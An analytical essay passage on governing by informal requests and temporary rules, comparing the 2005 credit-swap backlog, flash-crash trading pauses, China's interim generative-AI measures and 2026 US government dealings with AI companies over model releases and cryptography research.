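A credit default swap works like insurance on a loan or bond. The buyer pays a regular premium, and the seller compensates the buyer if the borrower defaults. According to GAO's *Credit Derivatives* (2007), the face value of these contracts grew from nearly $1 trillion at the end of 2001 to more than $34 trillion five years later. US law left the contracts largely unregulated, although regulators supervised the big banks and securities firms that dealt in them.

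Dealers' paperwork fell behind as trading grew. After each trade, a dealer typically wrote out the terms in a confirmation and faxed it to the customer, who checked it and faxed back a signed copy. Large firms averaged 644 trades a week in 2004 and 1,450 in 2005. Hedge funds added to the backlog by transferring their side of a contract to another party without telling the dealer, who might find out only when the new party paid the next quarterly premium. These transfers made up 13 percent of trading in September 2005 but 40 percent of the confirmations more than 30 days late.

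The standard contract already required the dealer's consent to a transfer. But a dealer who insisted on it could lose customers to rivals who did not, so dealers accepted transfers after the fact. Britain's financial regulator wrote to the dealers in February 2005 to express concern, and one of its officials called the situation "an accident waiting to happen". Firms still could not fix the problem alone, and no single regulator supervised them all.

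On 15 September 2005 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought the 14 largest dealers together with their American, British, German and Swiss supervisors. Less than three weeks later the firms, signing as the Major Dealers (2005), replied with a joint letter. Each promised to reduce its backlog of confirmations more than 30 days late by 30 percent by the end of January. They also agreed to give supervisors monthly figures and to refuse any transfer unless the customer had signed an industry protocol on consent or obtained consent in advance.

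This last promise needed little outside enforcement. Most transfers ended up with another dealer, and if a firm accepted one without consent, the dealer on the other side of the contract would soon find out. Some hedge funds hesitated to sign the protocol because they feared slow replies, and the dealers promised to answer within two hours. By the end of November, 2,000 firms had signed.

| Date | Confirmations more than 30 days late | Promised cut | Actual cut |
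|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2005 | 97,650 | | |
| 31 January 2006 | 45,288 | 30% | 54% |
| 30 April 2006 | 27,405 | 50% | 72% |
| 30 June 2006 | 15,997 | 70% | 84% |
| 31 October 2006 | 5,558 | | 94% |

The total backlog, including newer trades, fell from 153,860 to 37,306 over the same 13 months, even though trading generally increased. Dealers sent staff to meet their counterparts and compare records until they matched. They also cancelled trades that offset one another and raised the share of trades they confirmed electronically from 46 to 85 percent.

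The dealers told GAO that the regulators' involvement had been instrumental. They had reason to be polite about their regulators, but the figures support them. The industry had been trying to fix the transfer problem since at least 2002, and late confirmations then fell by more than half within about four months of the meeting. A trade-press report of the time, *Major dealers issue joint letter to Fed on credit derivatives*, said the Fed had apparently succeeded in coercing the industry. The dealers did need pressure, but mainly because each had to know that the others would act too.

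### Why the exposures remained

Three years later, credit default swaps helped bring the insurance group AIG close to collapse. The 2005 meeting could not have prevented this, because a confirmation records what a seller owes but does not make the seller more able to pay. If a bank buys $100 million of protection from a firm that can raise only $10 million, and the full amount comes due, the bank will be $90 million short even if the trade was confirmed correctly.

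AIG was not among the 14 dealers. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Wall Street's Golden Goose* (2011), the AIG unit that sold the swaps added $36 billion of them in 2005. Between September 2005 and July 2006, while the dealers were clearing their backlog, it completed another 37 deals, including one on a security backed 93 percent by subprime assets. In July 2007 Goldman Sachs demanded almost $2 billion in collateral from AIG because the market value of swaps it had bought from AIG had moved against the insurer. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve rescued AIG in return for a stake of about 80 percent. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), which conducted the official inquiry into the crisis, found that derivatives had magnified the losses on mortgages.

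Part of the explanation is legal. Williams (2009) told Congress in *Systemic Risk*, testimony on GAO's behalf, that no regulator had authority over everyone in the swap market. Bank supervisors could examine the dealers' books, but it was unclear how routinely they monitored sellers outside their authority. The other part is that the Fed needed the dealers to agree. Late paperwork was a nuisance to both the dealers and the Fed, but selling more swaps made the dealers money. Companies rarely volunteer to do less of a profitable business, so an agenda that depends on their consent tends to leave out the risks they profit from.

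The dealers had also protected themselves by warning in their letter that one or more major defaults could significantly affect their ability to meet the deadlines.

Still, the work helped somewhat during the crisis. In 2006 the dealers promised to build a central electronic record of their contracts. When Lehman Brothers, one of the 14, failed in September 2008, many people feared enormous losses on swaps that insured its debt. The next month, the market settled the contracts in that record with net payments of about $5.2 billion. If the 2005 backlog had remained, firms would have had much more trouble working out what they owed each other.

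### The bank meeting of 7 April 2026

On the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest US banks to a meeting at the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) revealed the meeting later that week. The chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive could not, but his bank already had access to the model through Project Glasswing. Officials wanted the banks to know that Mythos and similar models could make their systems easier to attack, and to take precautions.

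The warning was quick and well aimed. Many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry meeting. People familiar with the discussion told Bloomberg that Powell's presence was a sign of a risk to the whole financial system, unconnected with the administration's disputes with Anthropic. Within about a week, several large US banks were testing Mythos themselves.

The meeting of 7 April produced no rule, written record or public statement, according to *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, an essay on Yale's administrative-law blog Notice & Comment. The executives left without knowing whether the warning obliged them to do anything. In 2005, by contrast, the New York Fed announced its meeting the same day, and the dealers' letter listed promises that anyone could check.

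The essay argues that the warning may have changed the banks' legal position anyway. Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's main risks and respond to red flags. If a bank suffers a major attack, shareholders could argue that the Treasury secretary's personal warning was a red flag and the board ignored it. A 2023 SEC rule also requires public companies to describe material cybersecurity risks and how the board oversees them, so investors could ask why a bank's filings did not reflect the warning its chief executive had heard. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, can treat careless security as an unfair practice, and whether a company was careless depends partly on what it knew.

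No court has tested these arguments against an unrecorded briefing, and bank supervisors, not the Federal Trade Commission, normally police banks. But the first two problems are plausible, and the missing record makes both harder to resolve. A bank that acted sensibly on a vague warning would struggle to prove that the warning was vague, and a shareholder would struggle to prove that a warning the bank ignored was precise.

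Notice & Comment proposes that agencies agree in advance when to call such a meeting and who must attend, and afterwards send participants a written summary, which each company would pass to its board's risk committee. To address the objection that officials speak more frankly when nobody is taking notes that a court might later demand, it suggests that the summary could be confidential under the legal privilege that already protects bank examinations. That seems right for banks, but hospitals and energy companies run much of the same software and have no equivalent examiners. A confidential summary for five banks would not warn them.

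Secrecy also made it unclear who had decided to limit the release of Mythos. Anthropic presented the limit as its own choice. But Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economic adviser, said on television that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". Without a public agreement, outsiders couldn't tell whether Anthropic needed permission to release the model more widely or could decide that on its own.

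### Responses outside the United States

The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks and financial firms three days after the Washington meeting. In Britain, a group convened by the Bank of England discussed Mythos on 22 April and said in a statement that the financial sector was prepared for frontier AI and the wider risks, according to Bloomberg Law's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). The statement gave the public more information than the Treasury had, but the group included the institutions whose readiness was in question, and such claims are hard to check. Britain did have an advantage in AISI, which had tested the model.

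Regulators in the European Union had less to tell their banks. The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* reports that Mythos displaced much of the expected agenda at the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank. Most European regulators had not been able to test it. Asked how the European Banking Authority was responding, its new head, François-Louis Michaud, said the process was starting and his agency was considering the right answer. He added that the agency had already been hiring cybersecurity specialists, after gaining the power to supervise banks' key technology suppliers.

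Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, thought no governance framework existed for models like this one. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, worried about writing one too early or too late, which is the Collingridge dilemma again. Summoning companies is attractive partly because it lets regulators put off deciding when to write rules. But officials need something to tell the companies, and a regulator without access to the model can tell banks little that they haven't already read in the news.

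### The White House commitments of 2023

The main American attempt to govern AI through voluntary promises began on 21 July 2023, when the White House announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. ChatGPT was less than eight months old, and Congress had passed no law on models like it. The companies promised, among other things, to have both their own staff and outsiders test their models for dangers before release, to share information about risks, to protect the models' weights from theft and to develop ways to label AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

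The companies said they intended to keep the promises until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, so the voluntary commitments outlasted the binding requirement meant to build on them.

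In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring scheme and looked for public evidence that each of the 16 companies had met each part. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, but the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

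These scores measure disclosure, which is only part of compliance. The low security scores show that, two years after the promise, the public could not tell whether most of the companies had kept it. They do not prove that the weights were poorly protected, since a company could guard its weights well without saying how, perhaps because describing the defences could help a thief.

The swap dealers' promise was easier to check than the White House commitments because anyone could count late confirmations, and a data firm, Markit, combined the figures for the regulators every month. The White House commitments had no comparable measure, and nobody was responsible for collecting the results. Wang, Huang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be specific enough to verify and that companies publish how they meet them. For security commitments, an inspector could report a pass or fail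 without revealing the details.

### A staged release at the government's request

By 2026 the government was asking companies for specific decisions about individual models. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to selected partners because officials had asked it to. Officials needed no statute to make the request, and the limited release gave defenders some of the same head start that Project Glasswing had given them with Mythos.

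OpenAI had its own reasons to agree. In April it had limited another model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers, so it already used staged releases for hacking tools. But by the time officials made their request, the Commerce Department's order had kept Anthropic's Fable 5 offline for two weeks. A company in OpenAI's position could see, without being told, what might happen if it refused. Fable returned only after Anthropic accepted conditions that went beyond the export law behind the order.

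In a case like this, an outsider cannot tell whether the company cooperated willingly or out of fear, and the company may not be able to tell either. If OpenAI would have staged the release anyway, officials can expect similar cooperation from other companies that share its view of the risk. But if it complied because of the Fable order, the next request will work only while companies believe that Commerce could and would issue another order.

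Companies bargain too. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that an earlier version of the June executive order on testing would have set a voluntary review of up to 90 days, and that the signed version allowed 30. It quotes Politico, which called the change a victory for the industry. A government that relies on companies' consent has to make concessions to get it. Shorter reviews burden developers less and may persuade more of them to take part, but they give testers less time with each model.

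### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of major AI companies signed an accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) that six companies made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia took part in the White House meeting, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). Trump also signed an executive order that day establishing the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force that now handles incident reports.

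The accord gives each frontier model four layers of protection, including the company's own monitoring, independent auditors and scrutiny by the board. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the signatories called it "morally binding", with room for federal legislation later. By including independent auditors, the accord goes further than the 2023 commitments, which gave outside auditors no general role in checking whether companies complied.

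Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The deal let the administration show that it had acted on AI safety without regulating, an approach the vice president praised at the event, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. It also gave the companies a president's endorsement of controls they would run themselves.

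That may be too harsh, because independent audits can be demanding. Their strength depends on who chooses and pays the auditor, what the auditor may see, and what happens after a bad report. Credit-rating agencies before 2008 were independent too, but the banks whose securities they rated paid their fees. The White House was also considering whether to give the accord legal force. A company that expects this may comply carefully to show that a law is unnecessary, or do only the minimum so that the eventual law requires little.

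The task force set its first deadline, for hiring the outside auditors, on 3 December, nine weeks after the signing. In 2005, the New York Fed had its first numerical targets in less than three weeks. But regulators then were dealing with a problem that everyone could already define, and nobody has an equally simple measure of whether an AI company's internal controls work.

### The NSA and the code-breaking research

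In late 2026 the government sought restraint over research as well as products. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They found them while testing unreleased models and promptly told the US government. The weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers.

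Two days earlier, the *New York Times* had reported that the NSA, which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, had asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the request came some weeks before the story and that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed it.

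*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private conversations had been going on since the summer and that Google had also reported progress, though to a lesser extent. The companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The article also says that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the work, and that the administration asked for a pause, though it was unclear whether every company had agreed. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that on 8 December the NSA denied reports that it was slowing AI.

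In their statement, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. But they did not confirm the request or announce a pause. They defended testing on the grounds that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

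That division is sensible. Secrecy makes theft harder while banks and websites switch to the new standards. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, years ahead of schedule. A pause in research would leave less to steal, but it would also leave defenders unsure how long the old systems will stay secure. The NSA has another interest that complicates its advice, since it reads foreign communications and may benefit from a weakness that few others know about.

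VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them, "like a secret regulatory regime". He regards the cryptography talks as smart, proactive thinking. But if his account is right, officials have been secretly making the kind of decision that provoked an outcry over Fable 5. Customers, courts and rivals can't object to these decisions, and outsiders can't tell how many were mistakes.

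### The same agency and the academics, 1977 to 1981

The NSA had tried to restrain cryptographers before. In the mid-1970s it had a near-monopoly on advanced American cryptography. Then researchers at Stanford and MIT published the first public-key systems, which let strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the main professional society for electrical engineers. He warned that papers at an upcoming conference might violate the arms-export rules, the same rules that the State Department later used against printed-gun files. Meyer wrote as a private citizen, and the agency denied any part in the letter, but researchers took it seriously. MIT stopped mailing out copies of its paper for several months. At the conference that October, the Stanford professor Martin Hellman presented his students' work himself, on the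 advice of university lawyers who thought the students would be more exposed in a prosecution, but nobody was charged.

In 1978, the patent office issued secrecy orders on two encryption inventions by outsiders at the request of the National Security Agency. One of the inventors was George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The orders caused an uproar, and the government withdrew both within months. That year, Justice Department lawyers also advised that it would be unconstitutional to use the export rules to control what cryptographic research scientists published.

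The agency's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then tried persuasion. He met his critics, spoke publicly about the damage he feared and asked for a dialogue with universities. In February 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education proposed a compromise. Authors could send papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency could ask for changes, but the arrangement would bind neither side. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers sent in their papers, and open research in cryptography kept growing.

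The agency's request was less reasonable in 1977 than in 2026. The academics had invented new locks that would later protect online shopping and private messages but also make the NSA's eavesdropping harder. Delaying publication would have denied the public a useful technology. The AI companies had found flaws in locks already in use, and delaying publication gives people time to replace those locks.

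The 2026 request was also easier to make work, because the AI discoveries came from a few companies with expensive computers, secret models and much to gain from good relations with the government, whereas academics were numerous, built their careers on publishing and could do the work with pencil and paper. But dealing with a few companies removes a check on the NSA. The university researchers argued back in public and got Justice Department lawyers to look at the agency's powers. Companies that negotiate in private and need official goodwill for their next release are less likely to ask whether the NSA has the authority to make them stop.

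### Whether threats should become rules

Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, defended regulators' use of threats in *Agency Threats* (2011). By a threat he meant an informal signal, sent for example through a speech, a letter or a private meeting, that an agency may act unless companies change their behaviour. Wu thinks threats can be the right choice when an industry is changing fast and the facts are unclear, because a rule written then may address the wrong problem and be slow to undo, while a threat is easy to change. He thinks ordinary rules and enforcement become more appropriate once the industry settles down. Many legal scholars, however, see such threats as a way to dodge rulemaking procedures.

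Nathan Cortez, a law professor at Southern Methodist University, argues in *Regulating Disruptive Innovation* (2014) that threats agencies forget to replace can become weak defaults, which nobody revisits until a tragedy or some other massive failure forces them to. His main example is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and medical software. In 1987 the agency issued a draft policy on which computer products it would treat as medical devices. It revised the draft in 1989, never completed it and withdrew it in 2005. Computers changed enormously over those years, while companies worked from unofficial, outdated guidance.

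Cortez contrasts this with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and cable companies. In 2005 the FCC published four principles for an open internet, warning providers not to block lawful content or services. It tried to enforce them against the cable company Comcast in 2008, and in 2010 it adopted binding rules. Cortez thinks agencies should use threats this way, as a short step towards something with legal force. An agency afraid of acting too early can put a time limit on a rule or try a milder form of enforcement.

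Later events make the FCC a less attractive model. A court threw out the Comcast decision in 2010 and most of the binding rules in 2014. The commission wrote stronger rules in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024, and another court struck them down in January 2025. Turning threats into law did not bring stability, but it let companies read the rules, challenge them and get an answer about the agency's powers. Nobody has obtained such an answer about the export order against Fable 5.

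Wu and Cortez agree that threats suit the early days of a technology but disagree about when those days end. Wu's test works badly for AI because surprising models keep appearing and the facts may never settle, so officials could govern by private request indefinitely. Cortez's remedy works only if a statute lets the agency turn its threat into a rule. The FDA already had power over medical devices but failed to finish its policy. In 2026 the US government had no comparable licensing power over most frontier AI models, which is partly why officials were making requests.

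The Constitution also limits what officials can threaten. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a New York regulator could not coerce insurers into dropping a gun-rights group to punish its speech. Officials may still use persuasion under the ruling. Asking a company to delay a model differs from using pressure to silence a critic, though asking it not to publish mathematics comes closer to restricting speech.

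Officials without a statute can still follow part of Cortez's advice by putting their request in writing with an expiry date. The NSA could have asked for six months of secrecy while banks and websites changed their encryption, and it would then have had to justify any extension. When the date arrives, the companies are free to refuse an extension, and officials who still think the restraint is necessary have to take their case to Congress.

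## Issuing temporary rules

An agency with the power to bind companies can issue a temporary rule instead of a request with an expiry date. A temporary rule has an end date, or officials label it a pilot or an interim measure. Companies must obey it like any other rule while it lasts.

Temporary rules let officials respond to a surprise before they fully understand it, because a mistake should be easier to undo. People who would oppose a permanent rule may accept a temporary one. Officials can also learn things from a rule in force that they could not learn by studying the problem in advance, such as how often the rule applies and how companies work around it.

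How long a temporary rule lasts depends largely on what happens if officials do nothing. A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless someone renews it. An interim rule without such a clause, like the American drone registration rule of 2015, stays in force until officials replace it or a court strikes it down. Officials may correct a temporary rule, let it expire, renew it out of habit, or leave it alone for so long that it becomes effectively permanent.

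### What automated trading did on 6 May 2010

The flash crash began in the market for a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. According to the official account, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the company's automated program was set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

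That made sense only if heavy trading meant many people wanted to buy. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, took the first contracts and soon began trading many of them among themselves. The program counted this as ordinary volume. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell 900 in the next. If the same contracts circulated faster and volume reached 50,000, it would try to sell 4,500. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the short-term traders who stood between buyers and sellers never held more than about 6,000 contracts between them, so they could absorb only a small part of the sale.

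By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and standing orders to buy had fallen to less than 1 percent of their morning level. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover.

Individual shares had no such safeguard. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. Some shares sold for a cent because the only remaining offers to buy were placeholders that nobody had expected to use. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08. The stock market had circuit breakers that would halt all trading after a steep fall in the whole market, but this fall was too small to trigger them.

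Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders, though an obvious target for new restrictions, behaved much as they had on the previous three days, even while prices were collapsing. The five-second stop in Chicago suggested that pausing trading would be a simpler remedy.

### The first pauses

The SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, called the heads of the exchanges to a meeting, and the exchanges proposed a common rule. On 10 June, five weeks after the crash, the SEC (2010) approved it. If a stock's price moved 10 percent or more within five minutes, every American exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes to give buyers time to return. The rule covered only stocks in the S&P 500 and ran as a pilot until 10 December.

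The SEC acted well before it had a full explanation of the crash. Its staff and those of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published preliminary findings on 18 May and a final report on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Even the final report was incomplete. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the same futures market on the day of the crash by placing large orders he meant to cancel, and he later pleaded guilty. How much he contributed to the crash is still disputed. But the case for the pauses did not depend on his role, because a break in trading gives buyers time to return whoever started the selling. Officials who must write a rule before an inquiry ends can look for measures that would help under several explanations.

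Under the pilot, a pause began only after a trade at an extreme price, so one mistaken trade could halt a healthy stock. Within a week of the pilot's start, erroneous trades at about twice the market price paused the Washington Post Company's stock. The SEC still extended the pauses to about 1,000 large companies and many investment funds that September, and to all listed stocks in June 2011, while the exchanges designed a replacement.

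### Limit up–limit down

In May 2012 the SEC approved the replacement, "limit up–limit down", again as a pilot. It took effect in April 2013 and prevents extreme trades instead of reacting to them. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* explains that exchanges calculate a stock's average price over the previous five minutes and allow trades only within a band around it. The band is usually 5 percent either way for large companies and wider for many others.

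Under the new rule, if a large company's stock has averaged $100, nobody can trade it below $95 or above $105. Suppose a trader mistakenly offers shares at $80. The 2010 rule would have let the sale go through and then stopped everyone else from trading for five minutes. The new rule blocks a sale at $80, and other investors keep trading. But bad news about the company, for example, may justify a larger price move. If the market stays at the edge of the allowed range for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes and can then restart at a new level.

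The 15-second wait filters out most false alarms. More than 90 percent of the episodes in which a stock reached the edge of its band ended within five seconds, according to analyses cited in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019).

### The morning of 24 August 2015

The new rule faced its first severe test more than two years after it took effect, on a morning when share prices fell sharply around the world. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints the summary of an SEC staff study of that morning. The worst problems were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares or other assets but trade like a single share.

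Normally, if a fund becomes cheaper than the shares inside it, traders buy the fund and sell the shares, which brings the two prices together. That morning they often could not tell what the shares were worth. The New York Stock Exchange opens some stocks partly by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35, five minutes into the session, it had opened trading in only 38 percent of its S&P 500 stocks. Orders to buy or sell funds near the current price had fallen more than 90 percent below their usual level, and sellers pushed the prices of many funds far below the value of their holdings.

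Exchanges halted trading 1,278 times that day. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016) reports that 1,058 of these halts were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each, while 80 percent of such products had none. Halts tended to repeat because trading could resume before enough buyers had returned. When that happened, the first prices after the pause were poor guides to value, but the exchange used them to set the next price band. One financial adviser told InvestmentNews that his clients lost $5.5 million within three minutes of the opening. He had left instructions to sell their funds if prices fell by 15 percent, but the sales went through at losses of about 30 percent.

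The whole-market circuit breaker did not help either. After the flash crash, the SEC had changed its first threshold from a 10 percent fall in the Dow Jones Industrial Average to a 7 percent fall in the broader S&P 500. On 24 August the largest fund tracking the S&P 500 fell 7.8 percent, but the index itself fell only 5.2 percent because it still used Friday's closing prices for stocks that had not yet opened in New York.

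Regulators could hardly have found these faults by watching ordinary trading. The exchanges did not make the main corrections until November 2017. They barred any exchange from resuming trade in a paused stock until the stock's home exchange had held an auction to find a new price, and they gave those auctions more time when orders were badly out of balance.

### Nine years of pilots

The SEC made limit up–limit down permanent on 11 April 2019, after extending the pilot six times. *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility* (Hughes, Ritter and Zhang, 2017), a study by SEC economists, found that large, brief price swings were less common under the rule than before any single-stock pauses existed. It found weaker evidence that the rule also worked better than the 2010 pauses. Markets changed in other ways between these periods, so the rule may not explain all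 of the difference. Another study found that smaller stocks had more pauses and cancelled trades under limit up–limit down than under the 2010 rule. The SEC thought a fault in how exchanges set opening prices, which they had since fixed, could explain this result.

The case for making the rule permanent also rested partly on the hope that the 2017 corrections would work. When the SEC approved the rule, the exchanges had not yet published an analysis of those corrections, and there had been no morning like 24 August 2015 to test them. The SEC required quarterly statistics and an annual assessment from then on, and it could demand a special report after a major disruption.

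A related pilot lasted even longer and shows how regulators can get into the habit of renewing temporary rules. On the evening of the flash crash, the exchanges cancelled trades at prices 60 percent or more away from the earlier level. They chose this cut-off after the event, and an investor who had sold at 55 percent below the earlier level could not get the trade cancelled. In September 2010 the SEC approved a pilot that gave exchanges less discretion over which mistaken trades to cancel. It approved a permanent version only in September 2022, 12 years later, in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Cboe BZX Exchange, Inc.; Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2022).

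The last extension appears in a Federal Register notice (2022) and was that exchange's eighth in little more than three years. The exchange classed the change as non-controversial and received no comments, and the SEC waived the usual 30-day wait so that the pilot would not lapse. In one place the notice gives the old expiry date as the new one, apparently because someone had copied the previous filing. By then the end date was prompting little except paperwork, though each renewal may have been reasonable, since nobody wanted the rule to disappear while the exchanges worked on a permanent text.

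### China's interim measures

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, and gave the public until 10 May to comment. The draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (AGORA, 2023), required AI-generated content to be accurate and to respect intellectual property and privacy. Developers also had to submit a security assessment to the regulators.

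Some of the draft's requirements were impossible to meet. A language model produces likely text, and no developer knew how to make one that never stated a falsehood. The draft also required companies to guarantee that their training data was truthful and did not infringe intellectual property, although a model may learn from trillions of words. If a model produced forbidden content, the company had three months to retrain it to keep it from doing so again.

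On 13 July the regulator and six other government bodies published the final text as "interim measures", with substantial changes from the draft. The measures took effect on 15 August. In *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, Sun and Zeng call them the country's first binding regulation on generative AI.

| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | Companies must take effective steps to make it more accurate and reliable |
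| Training data | Companies must guarantee its truth and accuracy | Companies must work to improve its quality |
| Research and internal use | Development within the scope of the rules | Exempt if the company does not offer the service to the public in China |
| Security assessment | Before any public launch | For services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Forbidden output | Retrain within three months | Correct the problem and report it, with no fixed deadline for retraining |

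The government kept its political controls, including a requirement that content uphold "core socialist values". It gave way mainly on demands that would have stopped Chinese companies from offering chatbots at all. Chinese companies and academics had criticised the draft. White & Case's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker China* lists the ministries for science and industry and the economic planning agency among the other signatories of the final rules. They had more reason than an internet censor to want a domestic AI industry, so their involvement probably helped soften the rules.

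The interim measures have no expiry date, and by the end of 2025 regulators had added to them rather than replacing them with a permanent version. In February 2024 a government standards committee published detailed tests for companies seeking approval. In one, a company puts at least 1,000 questions to its model, and at least 90 percent of the answers have to be acceptable. This standard is demanding, but a company can meet it, unlike the April draft's requirement that content be true. By the end of 2024 the Cyberspace Administration had registered 302 generative AI services. Rules on labelling AI-generated content followed in September 2025.

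Companies therefore can't infer much from the word "interim" about how long a Chinese rule will last. China collected value-added tax under "provisional" regulations from 1994 until a permanent law replaced them in January 2026. The label makes it less embarrassing for officials to change the rule, but some changes will be expensive for companies that have built their approval procedures around the measures.

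### The embryo-editing rider

In April 2015 scientists in Guangzhou reported the first known attempt to edit the genes of human embryos. They used embryos that could not have developed into babies, but the experiment suggested that someone might soon try to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. That December the US Congress added a rider, a short extra provision, to its annual spending law.

The rider blocks trials of embryo editing indirectly. Anyone who wants to test a new medical product on people must apply to the FDA, and the trial may begin 30 days after the agency receives the application unless the agency objects. The rider bars the FDA from spending money to acknowledge an application for research that creates or modifies a human embryo with a heritable genetic change. It also treats any such application as never received, so the 30 days never start. The FDA can't approve the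 trial, reject it or ask the applicant for better evidence.

The wording also covers mitochondrial donation, which Congress had not debated in any depth. Mitochondria supply cells with energy and carry a few genes. A woman with faulty mitochondria can pass a severe disease to her children, and doctors can prevent this by using healthy mitochondria from a donor's egg. The FDA had asked the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, whether trials could be ethical. In February 2016, less than two months after the rider became law, the institute said they could, under strict conditions and using only male embryos at first, since men do not normally pass on their mitochondria. The rider prevented the FDA from acting on this advice. Britain had legalised the treatment in 2015, and in July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported that eight babies had been born after it.

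A spending law lasts a year, so Congress has to renew the rider every year, and it always has. In 2019 a House subcommittee left the rider out of its draft, but the full committee put it back within weeks. Members vote on the spending bill as a whole, and they need to pass it to keep the government running. The rider's supporters only have to leave last year's text alone, while anyone who wants to remove it must start a fight over "designer babies" for the benefit of a small number of patients.

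The delay in embryo editing has probably done patients little harm so far. Most scientists in the field still consider the technique too unsafe for use in pregnancy, and the FDA would probably have rejected an early trial. But Congress has also kept American families from mitochondrial donation, a treatment that Britain offers under supervision. A rule limited to gene editing would have avoided this, but Congress has not written one despite ten expiry dates.

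### Whether crisis laws should expire

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argued in *Regulating in the Dark* (2012) that legislators who act during a financial crisis rarely know what caused it. They adopt existing proposals, often prepared for another purpose. The American system makes laws hard to repeal, so mistakes persist. She therefore wants crisis laws to expire after a fixed period unless Congress reviews and re-enacts them, and regulators to be free to experiment with exemptions.

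John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, rejected automatic expiry as a remedy in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), named after the main US law passed in response to the 2008 financial crisis. He argued that, unlike ordinary investors, banks are organised and attentive, so serious reform can pass only when a crisis makes the public angry. Public attention then fades, but lobbying continues. If the law expires after five years, its opponents need only block a renewal, which is much easier than winning a repeal.

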